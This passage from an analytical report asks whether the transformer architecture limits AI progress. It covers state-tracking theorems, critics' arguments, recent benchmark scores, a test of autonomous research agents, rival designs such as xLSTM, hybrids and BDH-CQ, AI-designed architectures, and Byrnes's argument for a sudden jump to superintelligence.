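The theorems concern exact solutions and apply only once the input is long enough, which for the cups may mean very long. In a 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an ordinary transformer with 4·log₂ n + 5 layers can recognise any regular language on inputs of length n, if log₂ n is rounded up to a whole number. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for 262,144. The paper gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. With the right weights, an 80-layer model could therefore follow a longer series of swaps than most users would give it.

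Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such weights. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series of rearrangements of five objects, with the correct answer supplied at every step. Doubling the length a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical figure of 4. On their fitted line, 24 layers are enough for about 300 steps. Widening the network helped far less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model extended its range by only about seven steps.

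Transformers did much worse in other experiments. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), an ordinary transformer did no better than chance on series of more than eight rearrangements, even with eight times as much training as the models it was compared with. A design that feeds internal values back into the network solved series of every length up to 12 and half of those of length 16, but it failed on series longer than those in its training data. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests one reason for this difficulty. Transformers learned to track states fairly efficiently at a single length, but they needed far more data to handle a range of lengths because they tended to learn a separate solution for each one, while recurrent networks reused the same solution.

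A suitable architecture doesn't guarantee success either. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that a model with recurrence gave the right final arrangement of five objects after 256 swaps in 97.3% of cases. An ordinary transformer scored 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. But when each step could be any rearrangement instead of a single swap, every model in the comparison scored around 1%. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so this version is hardly more difficult in theory. At these lengths, what a model learns seems to matter more than what its architecture could represent.

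It is also unclear how often ordinary text requires this kind of tracking. During pretraining, a transformer has to predict each token in one pass, without writing out steps, so it may only approximate the answer when the text depends on a long series of changes. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage on formal problems may not carry over to general benchmarks, though they argue on theoretical grounds that it should make training more efficient even on unrelated tasks.

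Their own results on program code, the source of their main example, were mixed. After pretraining, their 7-billion-parameter hybrid scored 17.1 on a set of coding tests, against 19.6 for a closely matched transformer. After a further stage of training, the hybrid was slightly ahead, 32.9 to 32.1. These scores suggest that at this scale the ability to track state made little difference to coding, even though programs are full of variables that change. They test the theorem only indirectly, because coding tests probably depend more on writing programs than on tracing variables through them.

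## Do results show that today's language models are near a ceiling?

The theorems about single forward passes do not show whether language models are close to any limit in practice. If they are, scores on some important test should stop rising even as developers add computation and improve training. Several prominent researchers expect this. So far, scores have risen very fast on tests that a program can mark, but models still do badly at some research work that only experts can judge.

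### What the critics claim

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a system trained only to predict sequences of tokens, as language models are, never comes to understand the world. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that today's models are useful and have a market but won't lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that he said in 2026 that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are practically useless on video and industrial sensor data. He said this is why we still have no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

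LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. Suppose a camera films a hand pushing a cup off a table. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the shape of every splinter, which nobody can foresee, and training penalises each wrong guess. A JEPA first runs the film through an encoder, a network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers. It then predicts only the list for the next part of the film:

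error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the film so far, y is the part that follows, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Some versions also include an action a, such as the push. The encoder doesn't have to record the splinters, so it can keep the fact that the cup breaks and drop the rest. Training needs a safeguard, because an encoder that gave the same list for every film would bring the error to zero without learning anything.

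A robot can use the finished model to plan. It tests many actions in the predictor without moving, then carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun calls a network that predicts the results of actions a world model. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, describes a robot that used V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, to move objects it had never seen before. For now, such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026).

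Although the "A" in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA mainly changes what a network learns to predict. V-JEPA 2 consists largely of transformer layers, so LeCun could be right about the objective even if the transformer isn't the problem. His description fits current language models less well than earlier ones. They still produce one token at a time, but developers now also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. And as the magazine points out, models had to build complex internal representations to predict text as well as they do.

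Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the Seq2Seq translation system and later co-founded OpenAI, doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies mostly enlarged a recipe they knew would work. He expected a return to the age of research.

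Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people, meaning that what they learn on one task helps them less on others. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. He also gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

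Sutskever predicted that current methods would keep improving for some time and then "peter out". He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, and declined to describe the principle he thinks is missing. His evidence that it exists is human learning. He argued that evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving but can hardly have prepared us for mathematics or programming, so our ability to learn those suggests a better general method of learning. He conceded that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the method harder to copy. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also uses the brain as evidence.

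The same complaint includes poor sample efficiency, which means that models need far more examples than people do. The magazine article's writer learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while the cars of the self-driving company Waymo have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 100,000 times as far. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a learner driver has already spent years seeing and moving, Waymo's total includes miles driven after its system could already drive, and that system isn't a language model. Even so, these differences probably don't account for the whole gap.

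Other critics stress that most models' weights stay fixed after release. A model can use the text it receives for the current task, called its context, but it retains nothing afterwards unless other software saves notes for it. A new employee, by contrast, improves over months. Patel and Sutskever both consider continual learning important. Sutskever imagines a superintelligent system as being like an eager 15-year-old who can learn any job, and he expects much of its learning to happen after release.

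These claims place the fault in different parts of the system:

| Claim | Who makes it | Where the fault would lie | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text or pixels is the wrong objective | LeCun | Training | Larger language models stay below human level, especially with video and robots |
| Models generalise much worse than people | Sutskever | Probably training, though he has not said | Current methods improve further, then stall |
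| Models need far more examples than people | LeCun and Sutskever | Training, architecture or both | Models do well where practice material is plentiful and badly where it is scarce |
| Weights stay fixed after release | Patel and Sutskever | Deployment | Models do not get better at a job by doing it |
| One forward pass allows too few dependent steps | Follows from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems | Architecture | Models fail on long series of changes unless they write out the steps |

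Only the limit on forward passes clearly comes from the transformer. A new architecture might help with some of the other limits, but so might training the same layers in a new way.

### Scores on three hard tests

The ARC-AGI tests come from François Chollet, who wanted to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems rather than how much it knows. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into a small game without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

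| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, in OpenAI's own table) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, on a corrected set) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best result for the March 2026 launch, after a revision) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, on the standard harness) |

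The two FrontierMath scores, which the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026, come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty problem can make a correct answer count as wrong, so the correction alone would raise scores somewhat. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant only about 9% on the sound ones, so nearly all of the rise must have come from better systems.

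Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how few actions a model needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the organisers take the second-best of ten first-time human players, divide that player's number of actions by the model's, and square the result. Reasoning between actions does not count as an action. Each level's score is capped at 100%, and later levels count for more. A model that needs three times as many actions as the human scores 11% on a level, and one that needs one and a half times as many scores 44%. Halving the number of actions can therefore quadruple the score, which makes steady progress look more abrupt.

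Still, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% about three months later, while humans scored above 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000.

Part of such a score comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and scored 7.8%. OpenAI ran the same model with two settings that kept its reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it then scored 38.3%, almost five times as much. The title of OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*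 (2026), claims only a threefold gain, so the two gains may be measured from different baselines. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses made for the test.

Astra's score also depended on the setup. The standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reported that Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own context-management features. These results suggest that notes and retained reasoning can make up for some of the learning that fixed weights prevent, at least for the length of a game. Critics can still fairly object that a test of learning in a new game shouldn't depend so much on the software around the model.

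Targeted training is another possible cause of the gains. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says laboratories very commonly buy training data that looks practically identical to a test. Sutskever suspects that researchers design training tasks with the tests in mind, which would explain why models score better than their usefulness would suggest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score on that test to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

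Ning's results fit the view that models generalise poorly from what they practise. They don't show that the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came only from practice, because ARC Prize keeps the scored games private. Still, language models were far from a ceiling on these three tests in 2025. Sutskever expected further progress before a stall, so the scores don't refute his prediction, but they make it harder to argue that the stall has begun.

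### Research that no program can mark

Much research has no known correct answer to grade against. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

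They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering except for one bug in the surrounding software, which the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They also proposed hypotheses similar to the authors', but abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six hand-designed signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewing author called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half their budget unused.

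The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could provide a training signal for better research. If so, developers could correct some of the failures through training, without a new architecture. But the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work, because neither agent produced any.

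Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The models were also older than those with the best scores above, and Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the questions with different surrounding software, failed in nearly all the same ways. This makes the software a less likely cause, but it doesn't show how Opus 5 or Astra would have done.

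OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on internal records of many more tasks to show how often coding agents succeeded at work that the company's researchers gave them. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read its charts as a sign that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest. Agents working without human help finished only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and their success rates in July were much like the average for January to July.

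For comparison, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time at coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolated a figure of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from a general index of capability, which is 16 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's records. He warned that the comparison isn't like-for-like because the tasks differ.

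The tasks probably changed over the seven months, so a flat success rate isn't good evidence of a limit. OpenAI reports that its researchers handed over longer and more high-level work as the year went on, so tasks of the same nominal length may have become harder. An AI classifier also judged which tasks succeeded, and the charts leave out the cases it was unsure about. A researcher who steps in to change direction counts as an intervention even if the agent would have finished alone. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July. Naam could still be right if most of the added successes involved help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved help.

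### Faster progress at Anthropic

Newer evidence makes a general slowdown look unlikely. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data, which covered unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

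METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR expressed no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the review. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

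Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* discusses this report alongside work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. Rising costs would be consistent with an approaching limit, but an ordinary scaling law also predicts them.

Patel, in the same debate, argues that AI research, like mathematics, has checkable results, so models can practise it thousands of times and should come to exceed the best people at it, as they have in programming contests. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found were in choosing experiments and recognising dead ends, which are much harder to check. Whether Patel's argument or these failures matter more depends on how much progress in AI comes from improving a known measure and how much from open-ended questions, which Kirgis and colleagues say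 they don't know.

### What the results can tell us about architecture

Between o3 and Astra, developers changed the training data, the trial-and-error training, the amount of reasoning per answer and the software around the models. They may also have changed the architecture. Companies publish few details, and Astra's design was still in dispute in September 2026.

If these systems all used ordinary transformers, the transformer still had a great deal of room to improve in 2025, and better training and tools made it more capable. If some used a substantially different design, that design may account for part of the gain, and the older transformer could have been closer to a limit than the scores suggest. In both cases, the scores contradict a general ceiling on AI systems in 2025, but we can't infer from them how much further the plain transformer can go.

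Failures are just as hard to trace. The agents in the research experiment drifted from their instructions over several days, which could be because the network handles long texts badly or because it was trained on tasks that last only a few hours. A company could also keep training a transformer after release, so fixed weights aren't strictly a property of the architecture. This is difficult because new training tends to overwrite old skills and the company would have to retest every changed model. A design that made lasting updates easier would be an advantage, but the difficulty alone doesn't prove that such a design is necessary.

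To isolate the architecture's effect, researchers would have to train two designs on the same data with the same methods and tools, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small LSTMs and transformers. At the scale of the leading models, this would require a second very expensive training run. It would be cheaper to find a test on which transformers' scores stayed flat for several generations, despite targeted training, while a different design trained on the same material kept improving. None of the three benchmarks shows this pattern. LeCun's examples of video and household robots are better candidates, but language models could also be weak there because they are trained mostly on text.

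## Has any rival architecture beaten the transformer?

Several rivals have beaten the transformer in side-by-side tests, but by much less than the transformer beat the LSTM. Most of these tests used models much smaller than the leading ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives both designs the same amount of computation and the same kind of training text. The usual estimate of training computation, 6·N·D operations for N parameters and D tokens, omits attention's comparisons between tokens, so it understates how much computation a transformer needs on long texts. The two designs don't have to train on the same number of tokens. If one needs fewer operations per token, its developers can use the saved computation for more text or more parameters, and this is a legitimate part of its advantage.

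Equal tuning is harder to arrange. Engineers have refined training recipes for transformers since 2017, which favours the transformer. But the people who run a comparison are often the rival's inventors, who know best how to train it and want it to win. Using the same recipe for both designs may still favour one of them. The test should also cover several scales, because results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

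### Designs with a fixed memory

Mamba, DeltaNet and xLSTM come from different lines of research, but all three replace the transformer's growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. Linear attention is the simplest example. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is a sum over all the tokens so far:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q = M q

Because the matrix M does not depend on the query, the network can build it up while reading, adding vkᵀ for each new token and then discarding that token's key and value. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that one such layer, with vectors of length d, is equivalent to a recurrent network with a memory of d² + d numbers. For d = 128, that is 16,512 numbers, however long the text is. Full attention stores a key and a value for every token, which takes 256 numbers per token, or 2.56 million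 after 10,000 tokens.

The smaller memory makes exact recall harder. Two keys can share M without interfering only if they are perpendicular, and 128 dimensions have room for only 128 such keys. Beyond that, reading out one value brings in parts of others. Plain linear attention also has no way to replace an old entry. Suppose a text puts the ball under cup 3 and later under cup 5, and "ball" has the same key, of length 1, both times. M then returns 3 + 5 = 8. DeltaNet looks up what M already returns for the key and adds only the difference:

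M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

With β = 1, it adds 2 to the stored 3 and returns 5. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole memory by some factor at each step, so old entries fade. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets different dimensions of the keys fade at different rates, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.

Among these designs, xLSTM has had an unusually thorough comparison with the transformer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* draws on 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. Its measure of computation includes the attention operations that the usual estimate omits. Over an almost 100,000-fold range of computation, xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. The largest run used about 1/250 of GPT-4's estimated training computation.

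Much of xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less computation per token. At the best model size for each amount of training computation, models of both kinds fell close to a single line relating loss to number of parameters. Updating xLSTM's memory takes fewer operations than attention does, so the same amount of computation can train a larger model, which has a lower loss. The reduction in computation grows with the length of the text. At a fixed length, though, attention takes up a smaller share of a transformer's computation as its vectors get longer, so the reduction should shrink in very large models.

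xLSTM's advantage in generation speed is clearer. With 16,000 tokens of context, the largest xLSTM in the comparison produced each token faster than the smallest transformer.

The training comparison has weaknesses. The team included xLSTM's inventors, and the training recipe used for both architectures came from an earlier xLSTM model. Llama 2 is a 2023 design, and newer transformers might have done better. The researchers also compared only the loss, which is a poor measure of whether a model can retrieve one name from thousands of words earlier.

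### Keeping some attention

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, to find out how much full attention a hybrid needs. The ratio of linear to full-attention layers hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but recall improved markedly with more full attention, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full-attention layer. The paper recommends a ratio between three to one and six to one to match a transformer's recall efficiently.

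Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a hybrid at a larger scale in *Kimi Linear*. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters at a time. They trained it and a full-attention version with the same recipe, and the hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, including those with long texts. It also needed up to 75% less storage for keys and values and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

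*Kimi Linear* reports scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Full attention scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9, and a hybrid with Kimi Delta Attention 51.0. Replacing most of the attention with Gated DeltaNet therefore made little difference on this test, and most of the gain came with Kimi Delta Attention's finer control over forgetting. Moonshot designed that mechanism, so an outside replication would be valuable. The Olmo Hybrid model, by contrast, had no clear advantage over its matched transformer on coding.

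Moonshot has since used Kimi Delta Attention in a far larger model, K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters. Each token uses 104 billion of them, according to the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that at launch K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability and first among open models. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

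K3 is good evidence that a hybrid can work at nearly the largest scale in use, but much weaker evidence that the hybrid is better than a transformer, because Moonshot's announcement has no result for a transformer trained on the same budget. The company estimates that K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, and credits the new architecture, data and training recipe together. K2 had come out a year earlier, and at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, ordinary algorithmic progress would produce a 2.5-fold gain in about eleven months.

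### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps the store of keys and values but uses only part of it for each token. In DeepSeek's version, a small network called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. According to the business technology outlet Verdict, DeepSeek used it in an experimental model released in late 2025, reported little loss of quality, and roughly halved its prices.

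The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, only more slowly. Suppose that scoring a token takes a twentieth as much computation as attending to it, and that the model attends to only 2,000 tokens (both numbers are invented). For the last token of a 10,000-token text, full attention takes 10,000 units of computation and the sparse version takes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500, a fourfold reduction. With a million tokens the reduction is about nineteenfold, and it can never exceed twentyfold.

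Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, claims to have removed this limit by making the computation needed for selection grow only in proportion to the text's length. It says its model can reliably use up to 12 million tokens. The data company Appen evaluated the model and reported near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens and coding scores similar to those of leading models. But Verdict calls the claim about selection unverified. A former OpenAI researcher described the model as "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model, and Subquadratic has conceded that it did not train the model from scratch.

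The model's coding ability may come from the original model's training, so Appen's scores don't show whether a network with Subquadratic's attention would learn as well if trained from scratch. If the retrieval results hold up, the company has found a useful way to extend an existing transformer to very long texts, which is a much smaller claim than having built a new class of language model.

### The case of BDH-CQ

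Pathway, an AI company, calls its BDH designs "post-transformer". Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested a version with only 150 million parameters on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, which also uses puzzles with coloured grids. The model reads the solved examples one after another and updates a recurrent memory S. It then works on the new grid x in a loop:

H₀ = E(x, S); Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S); answer = G(H_R)

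E encodes the grid, F revises the internal values H a total of R times, and G turns the result into an answer. The model doesn't write out any intermediate steps. With two attempts at each of the 400 public tasks, it solved 21% at the lowest of three levels of this internal reasoning and 29.5% (118 tasks) at the highest. Frontier models score about 98%.

BDH-CQ's selling point is its low cost. Each task took about 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, which comes to $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2% for about $0.008 per task after a price cut, about eleven times as much. But this compares Pathway's hardware cost with OpenAI's retail price, which may include a profit margin and other expenses. Elsewhere, the paper gives a cost of $0.00265 per task for the same 118 solved tasks, which would make Luna only about three times as expensive.

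The two models also had very different training. Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles in the style of ARC, including the official training set, several public collections and examples of its own. Luna is a general language model that also writes, programs and answers questions. A small specialist will often be cheaper than a large generalist, whatever the architecture. The paper doesn't compare BDH-CQ with a 150-million-parameter transformer trained on the same puzzles, which would isolate the architecture's contribution.

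BDH-CQ learns new rules from examples during the test without changing its weights. Two earlier small recurrent models, HRM and TRM, needed training on the examples of the puzzles they had to solve, at a cost of $1.48 and $1.76 per task. In further tests, BDH-CQ learned up to eight arbitrary colour substitutions at once and applied them without error. It was less reliable at extending a rule. When the examples showed how to sort two to four coloured bars, it sorted five almost perfectly but eight in only 1 of 24 cases. With one eight-bar example to learn from, it sorted eight correctly in 13 of 24.

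Outside checks support the score but can't show how the model achieved it. Auditors from the Polish project Bielik AI and New York University reproduced it without access to the model's weights. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* presents the New York researcher, Richard Zhong, as an independent verifier, although he is a co-author of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the original transformer paper but not this one, says he replicated the result too. He takes it as evidence that architecture can drive the next leap in AI reasoning. Others can't easily test that claim because Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret.

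Pathway ultimately wants to build a model that learns from experience. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that transformers are poorly suited to this and that chain of thought is an add-on. BDH-CQ tests only a limited form of such learning, because it changes its memory but not its weights. Engdahl and colleagues also mention early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters that follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but they don't publish the curves. If that description is accurate, BDH improves with scale roughly as transformers do, so its advantage should not grow much in larger models.

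### Architectures designed by AI

If people have searched too narrowly, AI systems might find better designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models propose changes to DeltaNet, write the code, train the result and analyse it. The paper's original title was *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title.

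ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with models of about 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as "state of the art". *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes the 105 more plainly as designs that beat the DeltaNet baseline. Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of the best finalist and three human-designed architectures.

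| Design | 8 tests used during the search | 6 new tests | All 14 tests | Difference from DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | +0.97 |

The best AI design scored less than one percentage point above DeltaNet. The headline claim is that this gain was nearly three times Mamba2's, but differences this small may be partly noise. Gated DeltaNet, which was meant to improve on DeltaNet, scored lower, and about four-fifths of the gap came from a single test of yes-or-no questions. Choosing the best of many candidates also tends to favour lucky ones. On the six tests not used in the search, the best design gained only 0.25 points.

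The finalists also used more memory than DeltaNet and processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training. If the models had been trained for the same amount of time instead of on the same amount of text, some or all of the gain might have disappeared. The table doesn't include a transformer, so it can't show that ASI-Arch found a better design than the transformer.

The number of successful designs grew steadily with the number of experiments, a result Xu and colleagues emphasise. Because a design succeeded by beating a fixed baseline, this count measures how easy the baseline is to beat, and most of the early candidates had already beaten it. Few of the ideas were new. A language model that classified their origins attributed 52% to published research and 10% to original invention, with the original share falling to 7% among the 105 selected designs.

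*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable model and a fairer test. The team set up sixteen agents based on GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different scientific field, and gave more turns to those whose proposals had improved on the best design so far. The team gave less training text to designs that needed more operations per token and rejected any that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

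After 80 rounds with models of about 150 million parameters, the agents' best design added a second, simpler memory to the baseline's matrix. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat the baseline in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. This is better evidence that AI can improve an architecture, but the comparison was again with other linear-attention designs.

### Why do the rivals finish so close together?

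One explanation is that training data and computation set the limit, and any competent design gets about as much out of them as any other. The single line for xLSTM and the transformer fits this explanation, because the way tokens exchanged information mattered mainly through how much computation it required. Tests of ASI-Arch's design rules hint at the same thing. When Xu and colleagues applied the rules to other families at 340 million parameters, the weakest gained 2.05 points and the strongest 0.35, which narrowed the gap from 2.3 points to 0.6.

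In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the plain LSTM fell further behind the transformer as computation grew. That result counts against the strongest version of this explanation because it shows that architecture can hold a model back. Data and computation could still be the main limit for newer designs if all of them have overcome the LSTM's weaknesses.

Alternatively, the designs may share a deeper limit. All the language models in these comparisons learn to predict the next token, mostly from web text, and keep their weights fixed afterwards. Many also have the same overall structure. xLSTM alternates its memory layers with the same kind of feed-forward network as a transformer, and Liu and colleagues' agents could change only the recurrent layer, not the model's depth, width or feed-forward network. If the shared parts cause the limit, we should expect these designs to perform about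 equally, and the comparisons tell us little about designs without those parts. People learn from far fewer examples, which suggests that the amount of text isn't the fundamental limit.

Selection probably also partly explains why published rivals perform close to the transformer. Researchers tend to drop designs that train slowly on graphics processors or do much worse than a transformer.

The two readings lead to different predictions about a system that changes the shared parts, such as one with LeCun's JEPA objective. If data and computation are the bottleneck, the system should end up near the same curve as a transformer trained on the same data. If the shared approach is the bottleneck, the system should learn more from that data and keep its lead as both systems grow. Comparisons that replace only the attention layers can't show which reading is right, and BDH-CQ, which changes more,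 hasn't yet been compared with a matched transformer.

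## Is there a far better architecture to find, and would it bring a sudden jump?

Published alternatives to the transformer get similar results, but they share so much of its design that this doesn't rule out a far better architecture of another kind. People who expect such an architecture often point to the human brain, which learns from much less data than a language model does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes this argument in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months. Byrnes calls a system superintelligent if it works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

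### The argument from the brain

Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He argues that its design must be fairly simple because it has to fit into the human genome. There has also been little evolution since our split from chimpanzees, yet people with one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

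Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories about its six layers contradict one another, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models. If one of the theories were correct and complete, engineers could use it to write a program that sees, talks and founds companies. Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered and that language models lack it. He expects a system with this core to learn by trial and error and by planning, which would make it a new paradigm, since language models mostly imitate human text.

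Two of Byrnes's estimates imply a sudden jump. He thinks the new kind of AI would reach human level with a thousandth of the training computation that language models used in 2022, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. A team of fifteen could do that research in two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same interval takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away.

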